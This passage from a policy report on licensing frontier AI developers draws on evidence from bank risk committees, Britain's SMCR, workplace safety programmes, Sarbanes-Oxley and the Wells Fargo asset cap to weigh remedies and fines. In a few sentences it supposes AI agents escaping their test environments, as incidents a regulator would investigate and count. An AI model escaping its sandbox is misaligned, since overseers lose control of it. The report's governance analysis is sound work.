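Stulz and colleagues explain the difference by looking at which banks had no committee before the law. These banks tended to be smaller and simpler, with more capital to absorb losses. Their full boards could follow the risks, so they had little use for the committee the law required. Frontier developers look more like the complex banks that chose to have one, which is a reason to expect more from a committee at a frontier developer.

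But the argument assumes that a board adopts whatever serves its shareholders. A developer's shareholders would bear far less of the harm from a failure than a bank's, so the board might refuse a committee that would be very useful to everyone else. The bank studies can't show what happens when a law requires such a board to set one up anyway.

In 2017 one of the researchers interviewed the chairs of 14 bank risk committees at length. The chairs talked to their chief risk officers without going through the chief executive, and Stulz and colleagues conclude that the committees were not rubber stamps. But the chairs were describing their own work. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5, they rated how often they disagreed with management about risk policy at an average of 1.7. They also estimated that more than half of their meeting time went on regulatory matters, such as preparing for the next inspection.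 An AI licence that requires its committee to approve a long list of reports could use up time that members might otherwise spend asking about tests.

Having both a board risk committee and a chief risk officer does not guarantee that a bank will avoid large losses. JPMorgan Chase had both in 2012 when a flawed trading strategy in London cost it $6 billion, as Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out. The case is a poor guide to whether such structures prevent collapse, because the bank survived easily.

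### Britain's named managers

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime is the closest equivalent outside aviation to a statutory accountable executive. Each senior manager at a bank needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of responsibilities. Regulators can act against a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area of responsibility. Firms must also certify each year that certain staff below that level are fit for their roles.

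The main evidence is the Bank of England's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), written by the arm of the Bank that supervises financial firms. According to Regulation Tomorrow's summary of the same title (2020), senior people took greater responsibility for their actions, and firms and the regulator found it easier to hold them to account. About 95% of the firms surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour.

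That figure deserves little weight. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, notes that the survey covered 120 firms, under a tenth of the 1,500 or so under the regime. The firms also had a reason to sound positive because they were answering their own regulator. According to DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime*, the evaluation also found a drawback that firms had no reason to invent, a lack of diversity in recruitment.

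Bankers gave a more mixed account to their trade association, UK Finance. Its *SMCR* reports that managers clearly understood how regulators could hold them accountable, but that some thought the regime had encouraged people to focus on recording decisions instead of on the firm's culture. The decision records proposed earlier for AI developers could have the same effect, particularly if managers see them mainly as a way to protect themselves.

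None of this evidence compares losses or misconduct with those of a comparison group. All British banks came under the regime in March 2016, so there is no British bank outside it to compare them with. Insurers followed in December 2018 and most other financial firms a year later, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report*. A researcher could use those dates to compare firms already under the regime with firms not yet under it, although banks and insurers do different business and misbehave in different ways.

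Ministers have since consulted on cutting the regime's burden on firms without weakening its overall effect (HM Treasury, *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, 2025). Their proposals included taking the certification rules out of statute and requiring advance approval for fewer posts. Regulators had already begun to decide applications faster. The reforms respond to complaints about cost and delay, so they are weak evidence about whether naming managers changed what banks did. They do suggest that an AI regulator should be able to approve an accountable executive within weeks, or companies will attack the whole idea because approvals are slow.

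### California's safety programmes

Since July 1991 California has required every employer to have an injury and illness prevention programme. The employer must name the people responsible, look for hazards, investigate accidents and train staff. The programme resembles a small safety management system, and the rule covers more than 700,000 workplaces.

In *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program*, a RAND study, Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues (2011) examined whether employers that broke the rule had more injuries, and whether injuries fell after an inspector caught them. They distinguished citations for breaching the general duty, which often meant that the employer had no written programme, from citations for breaching a specific duty, such as the duty to train staff.

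| What the inspector cited | Injury record before the inspection | Injury rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Only the general duty, often a missing document | Better than at workplaces with no breach | No effect |
| A specific duty, such as training or investigating accidents | Worse than at workplaces with no breach | 22% lower the next year |

The 22% figure applies to inspections that were not prompted by an accident. After a citation for poor training, injuries fell by 44%. At a workplace with 100 employees, citing any specific duty would prevent about one injury a year on average.

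Inspectors mostly found the document missing on first visits to small workplaces, where the owner might run a safe shop and never have heard of the rule, so a missing document was no sign of danger. Yet it was the breach they cited most. Inspectors cited only the general duty in about two-thirds of the inspections that found any breach of the rule, and they cited a specific duty in 5% of inspections. Senior officials told the researchers that inspectors often asked only whether the document existed.

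The encouraging figures come from a federal survey of injury rates, but the injury reports that insurers send to the state showed no effect. An employer that inspectors catch neglecting training may also repair its machines at the same time, so the training may not explain the whole improvement. Some workplaces will also have had unusually many injuries in the year before the inspection and a normal number afterwards. The researchers found no sign that California's rate of fatal accidents improved relative to other states after the rule took effect.

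Mendeloff and colleagues suggest that an inspector who finds a hazard should ask managers how their safety programme let it appear. An AI regulator could ask the same question after every incident. If a group of agents got out of a test environment, for example, the company would have to identify the part of its safety framework that should have prevented the escape and explain why it didn't.

Pennsylvania offered a reward instead of a penalty. Since 1994 firms with a certified safety committee of workers and managers have received a 5% discount on their insurance for workplace injuries. Liu, Burns and colleagues (2010), in *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*, found no overall effect on injuries, because many firms in the scheme did not follow its rules. Firms that did follow them, for example by training their committee members, had better results, and Liu and colleagues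 think the scheme probably prevents injuries where firms carry it out.

*Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* found a similar pattern during the pandemic. Enrolling in the programme had a weak and inconsistent link with injuries, but firms that completed their action plans had up to 14% fewer non-Covid injuries that kept people off work. This result has the same flaw as a comparison of careful and careless banks, because the firms that finished their plans may simply have been better run. Some may also have learned to record serious injuries as minor.

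### Factories that had to plan

The best evidence in favour of a mandate comes from pollution regulation. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, evaluated state laws that made factories review their production and draw up goals and procedures for reducing toxic pollution, which Coglianese and Lazer would class as management-based regulation. Among just over 31,000 plants, some of them in the 14 states with such laws, toxic releases fell by more where plants had to plan. The advantage lasted about six years after a state adopted its law and then disappeared.

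Factories reported their own releases, and states that pass such laws may differ from those that don't. But this is a much fairer test than most, because a plant doesn't choose its state's laws the way a bank chooses its committees. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* used differences in when states adopted pollution-prevention programmes, and also found that the programmes can reduce releases.

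The effect may have faded because plants found the cheap reductions first and later rewrote the same plan each year. A licence could respond by requiring a fresh analysis every few years from people who did not write the last one. A deeper problem is that many plans would have paid for themselves, because a factory that wastes less of a chemical also buys less of it, whereas a developer that discovers it should delay a model loses revenue by doing so. Bennear's result is therefore good evidence that compulsory planning uncovers problems, but weaker evidence that companies fix the expensive ones.

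### Audit committees after Enron

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made American stock exchanges require every listed company, with few exceptions, to have an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors. It is probably the largest experiment in mandated board structure, but its effects are hard to study because it left almost no listed companies outside the rule for comparison. Much of the evidence comes from the years before the Act, when companies could still choose.

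Anup Agrawal and Sahiba Chadha (2005) matched 159 companies that had to correct their published accounts with 159 similar companies that did not. The independence of the board and of the audit committee was unrelated to the chance of a correction. Companies were less likely to need one if an independent director on the board or the audit committee had a background in accounting or finance. April Klein (2002), however, found that large companies with more independent audit committees manipulated their earnings less. The benefit came from having a majority of independent members, and she found no further gain from making every member independent, as the law later required.

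The legal scholar Roberta Romano reviewed the research in 2005 and concluded that it did not support the mandate. Her reading was fair, but the studies she had all compared companies that had chosen their own committees. Vidhi Chhaochharia and Yaniv Grinstein (2007) came closer to testing the effect of compulsion by examining share prices when the new rules were announced. Companies that would have to change most gained value relative to those that already complied if they were large, but lost value if they were small. Investors evidently expected the rules to help large companies, but this does not prove that the committees later caught more fraud.

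For a frontier AI licence, the accounting evidence supports requiring expert members more than it supports requiring every member to be independent. Independence is still worth requiring because an AI committee would have to depend far more on its members' own willingness to refuse than an audit committee does, which can rely on outside auditors and detailed accounting rules.

### Where the studies agree and clash

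The studies of mandates all found that requiring a firm to have a particular body or document does little by itself. Banks that were forced to create committees did not reduce their risk, and workplaces that wrote a safety programme where they had lacked one did not reduce injuries. Researchers who measured what people did, such as training staff or completing a plan, usually found some benefit.

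The bank studies' seemingly conflicting results on whether risk functions work can both be true, because the studies measured different things. Ellul and Yerramilli measured rank, pay, experience and activity, whereas Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether a committee or officer existed. A bank whose risk officer was ignored could satisfy the law but would score poorly on Ellul and Yerramilli's index. Nobody has tested the combination that a well-drafted licence would create, in which a regulator forces a company to give its risk staff high rank, secure pay and direct access to the board.

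The disagreement about expertise is more genuine. Minton and colleagues found that financial experts on bank boards were associated with more risk before the crisis, but Stulz and colleagues found that experts on voluntary risk committees were associated with fewer bad loans. This may be because the directors had different jobs. A former banker on the main board is there partly to help the bank make money, while one on the risk committee has been asked to look for problems.

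Several research designs reduce the bias that arises when firms choose their own structures. Researchers can compare firms just above and below a legal threshold, as they did with American banks, or use the different dates on which states adopted a law. The strongest design is random assignment, which California uses to choose some workplaces for safety inspections. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) found that injuries at those workplaces fell by 9.4% compared with similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked. The study tested inspections rather than safety programmes, but it shows that an ordinary regulator can run an experiment.

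A frontier AI regulator with about eight licensees couldn't measure a condition's effect by comparing companies just above and below a threshold, because too few would be near it. It could instead introduce some conditions in a random order. For example, four companies, drawn by lot, might have to send every safety warning to their directors within 24 hours from January, and the other four from the following January. After a year, the regulator could compare how long warnings took to reach directors in each group. With only eight companies, it could detect only a large difference, and the four that started later would have weaker protection for a year. This method would therefore suit refinements better than basic safeguards such as a power to halt a model.

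### Events too rare to count

None of these methods can measure whether a structure prevents catastrophes. If a governance condition halved each developer's yearly chance of causing one, from 1% to 0.5%, the chance that eight developers would go ten years without a catastrophe would rise from about 45% to 67%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the condition worked.

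A researcher would need about 4,700 company-years with the condition and 4,700 without it to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards. Eight companies would take nearly 1,200 years to produce that much data in total.

The 2007–08 crisis is the closest any of the studies comes to a disaster, and it was a single event that hit every bank at once. Even Ellul and Yerramilli's measure of extreme risk covers about 13 bad trading days a year, which most banks survive.

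Researchers can count smaller failures instead, such as agents leaving their test environments or evaluators receiving a model too late. These counts are useful but can mislead. RAND's *States with Low Workplace Nonfatal Injury Rates Have High Fatality Rates* (2012) found that American states with lower reported injury rates tended to have higher rates of death at work. Deaths are hard to hide, so Mendeloff, who led the work, concluded that those states were probably under-reporting injuries and that a higher count can indicate a better safety programme. A regulator comparing two developers should therefore be wary of assuming that the one with fewer reported incidents is safer.

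## Enforcing the conditions

Suppose an assessor reports two breaches at the invented company. The post of safety officer has been empty for 40 days, and the board risk committee approved the last three releases without reading the evaluators' objections. The regulator has to choose a remedy for each breach that it can defend if the company appeals.

### Five remedies and the proof for each

A regulator should need more proof for a harsher remedy. A licence could set the steps out like this:

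| Remedy | What the regulator must prove | At the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Order a correction | A breach of any term | Fill the post within 30 days |
| Require a new officer or director | The person does not qualify, or has failed in the job after a warning | Replace the committee's chair |
| Bar a release | A required approval or record is missing | No release until the committee has answered the objections |
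| Cap growth | Serious breaches that continued after an order to correct them | No training run larger than the last one |
| Suspend the licence | Immediate danger, or breaches that continued under a cap | Stop training and releasing covered models |

The regulator should not have to prove that a model is dangerous before barring its release, because the lack of approval already breaches the licence. Removing someone from their post requires a hearing, since they may have done the job as well as their managers allowed.

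The FRONTIER Act would give the government a strong emergency power but little power over ordinary governance failures. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use only if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, which a vacant governance post would rarely do. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to show adequate evidence.

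For lesser problems at the largest developers, a licensed verifier would recommend corrections, and the developer would have 14 days to say what it had done or planned to do. The bill would penalise a developer for not replying but does not expressly require it to make the correction, which a licence should do.

### Proving that a committee does not matter

An inspector can use payroll records to prove that a post is vacant. To prove that a committee has no influence, she has to show that the company would have made the same decisions without it. The members will testify that they considered every objection and disagreed with it. In the earlier example, there was about a 63% probability that a committee that had delayed none of 20 releases was a rubber stamp. That nominally passes the "more likely than not" test used in most civil cases, but the company's lawyers would point out that nobody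 has measured the rates used to calculate that figure.

Private messages usually provide better evidence. The American bank Wells Fargo admitted in 2016 that staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee, cites notes of a meeting at which Betsy Duke, then the board's vice chair, asked a regulator why it was writing to her instead of to the department manager. Another director had complained that the board was spending too much time on the sales scandal. Until 2017, the bank also had a policy of using legal privilege to withhold documents from regulators and its own board.

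A drafter can make a condition about the committee's influence easier to enforce by defining influence through events that either happened or did not, such as a notice sent on time or a written answer to an objection. The licence could then shift the burden of proof to the licensee: "If the licensee twice in 12 months fails to give the committee a report or notice that this licence requires, the regulator may treat the committee as not functioning, unless the licensee proves otherwise from records made at the time."

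### The Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo is the best-documented case of a regulator punishing a company for weak governance. By 2018 the bank had a board risk committee and a chief risk officer, as the rules required. The Federal Reserve had been criticising the bank's risk management in confidential letters for about five years, with little result.

On 2 February 2018 the Fed barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, which was $1.95 trillion in assets according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed caps growth at Wells Fargo over sham accounts, other consumer abuses* (2018). The bank could still take deposits and make loans, according to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018). It would replace four directors within the year, and every current director had to sign the order.

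The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) gave the bank 60 days to submit two plans. The first had to explain how the board would hold managers to account and ensure that risk staff had enough "stature, authority, and resources". It also had to give the staff who oversaw compliance and operational risk their own reporting lines to the chief risk officer and the board. The second covered the risk controls. An outside reviewer acceptable to the Fed would then check the results. The cap would stay until the Fed had accepted both plans, the bank had carried them out and the review had satisfied the Fed. A second review would later test whether the changes had lasted.

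The bank agreed to all this and gave up its right to a hearing or an appeal, so the Fed never had to prove its case. A frontier developer might refuse to sign, so the licence needs to include the power to cap growth from the start.

### Two rejected plans

Wells Fargo sent the Fed its first plans in April 2018. Fed staff replied in May that the plans were too incomplete to evaluate. After two extensions, the bank submitted another version in October, which the Fed rejected in March 2019, citing errors and "illogical timeframes".

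Documents collected by the House investigators suggest that the bank's leaders were focused on getting the cap lifted. The bank had itself asked for the September 2018 deadline for the first outside review. In June 2018 the chief executive, Tim Sloan, told three directors that his team could resubmit its plans on time but should ask for an extension anyway. One of his reasons was to let the incoming chief risk officer read the plans early and so "reduce the chance she will recommend any fundamental changes". Two of the directors replied that his logic was sound.

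Sloan resigned in March 2019, two weeks after telling Congress that the bank had made the improvements in board oversight the Fed wanted. Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee agreed with the Democrats on the main point, concluding that the bank was no closer to complying when he left than when he took over in 2016.

### What made the bank change

Charlie Scharf became chief executive later in 2019. According to *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* (Levitt, Bloomberg, February 2025), the bank then hired thousands of people to oversee risk, spent years mapping its procedures, and made the executives responsible for repairs defend them before a panel. The panel scored the work from 1 to 100, and an executive whose score was too low had to redo part of it.

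The bank sent the Federal Reserve the outside review in 2024. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, announcing that the bank had met the conditions. Its governors had voted unanimously, according to Banking Dive. The rest of the order remained in force until the Federal Reserve (2026) ended it in March 2026, after the second review.

Barr (2025), in *Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination by Governor Michael S. Barr*, credited focused management, strong board oversight and strict supervision. The timing supports him on management, because the cap was just as strict in Sloan's last year as in Scharf's first, but the bank made much less progress under Sloan. Supervision probably helped to change the management, though, because regulators had publicly criticised both the bank's progress and the board's decision to pay Sloan a bonus for 2018. The cap also kept the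 consequences of failure visible to each new set of managers, which the confidential letters had not done.

Some critics doubted that the bank had changed enough. The day after the announcement, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee urged the Fed to reverse its decision. Senator Warren had argued in late 2024 against even holding a vote, citing the bank's record of breaking anti-money-laundering rules.

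A regulator copying the cap should define in advance the conditions for lifting it. Levitt reports that the bank and the Fed took months to agree on what it meant to "adopt and implement" a remedy. Because the first condition was an acceptable plan, the bank's leaders put their effort into writing plans. An AI licence could instead keep a cap in place until an outside assessor has followed a set number of real warnings through the company and found that each reached someone with the power to act on it.

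### What the seven years cost

Levitt estimates that Wells Fargo missed more than $36 billion in profits, and by the time the cap ended the estimate had reached about $39 billion, according to InvestmentNews' *Fed ends Wells Fargo's asset cap restriction, opening long-blocked path to growth*. These figures leave out the billions the bank spent on repairs, and they assume it would have grown as fast as its rivals, which is optimistic for a bank in the middle of a scandal. *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* reports that other large American banks grew their assets by 18.5% to 141.8% while the cap was in force.

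The cap also hurt Wells Fargo's customers. When the government launched emergency loans for small businesses in 2020, the bank expected to reach the cap after arranging $10 billion of them. The Fed soon loosened the cap for those loans, but the program's first $349 billion ran out days later, when the bank had arranged only about $120 million. A cap on a developer's computing power would need a similar exemption for safety tests and security fixes from the start, or the company could blame the cap for skipping them.

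### Fines compared with the cap

Two other regulators fined Wells Fargo a total of $1 billion in April 2018. The bank set aside another $800 million for the fines and still reported a profit of $4.7 billion for the first quarter (Wells Fargo, 2018). The Federal Reserve's cap on the bank's assets cost it roughly $5 billion a year, and nobody could say when the cap would end.

The maximum fines for frontier developers are much smaller in proportion. The last column of this table assumes a developer with annualised revenue of $50 billion.

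| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Cost of one breach lasting a year | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 0.002% |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million to $3 million | 0.002% to 0.006% |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | $1 million a day per violation | $365 million | 0.7% |
| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order | $10 million a day per violation | $3.65 billion | 7.3% |

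The developer earns about $1 million every ten minutes. If a new model would add 10% to its revenue, or about $13.7 million a day, waiting two weeks for a safety test would cost it $192 million. The FRONTIER Act would fine it at most $14 million for releasing the model in breach of its framework for those two weeks. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance, and the developer would probably fear a court order more than the fine.

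Small fines can still be useful when the breach is easy to prove. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. In its published framework, OpenAI promises to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no such tiers for the models released since May and alleges at least three violations. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. Anyone can check the claim by reading the documents, but three maximum fines would equal half an hour of OpenAI's revenue. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack relies on older laws.

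A larger fine does not guarantee a working compliance programme, as prosecutors found after Boeing's settlement. Fines suit single lapses, such as a late notice. When a governance structure does not work, a cap on the licensee's operations is better because it stays in place until the fault is fixed.

### Whether a regulator would ever withdraw a licence

Critics can argue that no government would shut down a company whose models run in hospitals, banks and government agencies, particularly if a foreign rival would gain. The company would know this and ignore the threat.

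This is a good reason not to rely on withdrawal alone. A regulator with intermediate remedies can block the next model while the current ones keep running, much as Wells Fargo's branches stayed open under the Federal Reserve's asset cap. Governments have been more willing to act than the objection assumes. The FAA limited Boeing's production after the 2024 blowout, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department's export ban led Anthropic to switch off two models for 18 days.

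A cap is also easier to maintain than a suspension that must be renewed. The cap on Wells Fargo stayed in place until the Fed acted to remove it, so the pressure on the bank continued without further action by officials. A final emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding, so officials would have to defend the order against the company's lobbyists four times a year. Expiry sensibly guards against abuse of an emergency power, but it would weaken a remedy for slow failures of governance.

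The objection is stronger against a long cap. A bank can survive seven years without growing, but a developer limited to the computing power of its last training run for that long would almost certainly fall behind the frontier. A cap would therefore be a harsher punishment for a developer than for a bank, and the regulator should impose one only after orders to correct the fault have failed.

### Whether a certified structure protects directors

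OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and Delaware law lets shareholders sue directors who fail to oversee a company's main risks. Under the *Caremark* decision of 1996 and later cases, directors are liable if they made no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and knowingly ignored its warnings. Directors of a company with a licensed committee and a favourable audit have an obvious defence to the claim that they made no such effort.

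Two shareholder suits against Boeing's directors suggest that having a board safety committee might affect whether such suits can proceed. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed a suit over the 737 Max crashes, partly because the board had lacked a committee responsible for aircraft safety. Boeing had created one by the time shareholders sued over the 2024 blowout, and a Delaware court dismissed that suit. The facts of the two cases differed, so the committee may not explain the results.

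The loss of protection for the public would be small. Directors rarely lose *Caremark* cases, and the claims compensate the company, not people harmed by its products. The conditions proposed here would also make the second kind of claim easier to bring. If the safety officer must tell the committee within 24 hours that a safeguard has failed, a director cannot later say she never knew. The licence could also state that compliance is no defence to an injured person's claim, though this would bind the courts only if a statute backed it.

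The July text of the FRONTIER Act would bar people harmed by a catastrophe from suing the licensed verifier that had assessed the model, except for death or serious injury that they could prove its wilful misconduct had caused. The bill partly compensates for this immunity by requiring the government to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That gives verifiers a reason to assess models carefully, provided officials are willing to revoke the licence of a firm that the largest developers depend on. The developer would get no such immunity, but could offer the verifier's favourable report as evidence of its own care.
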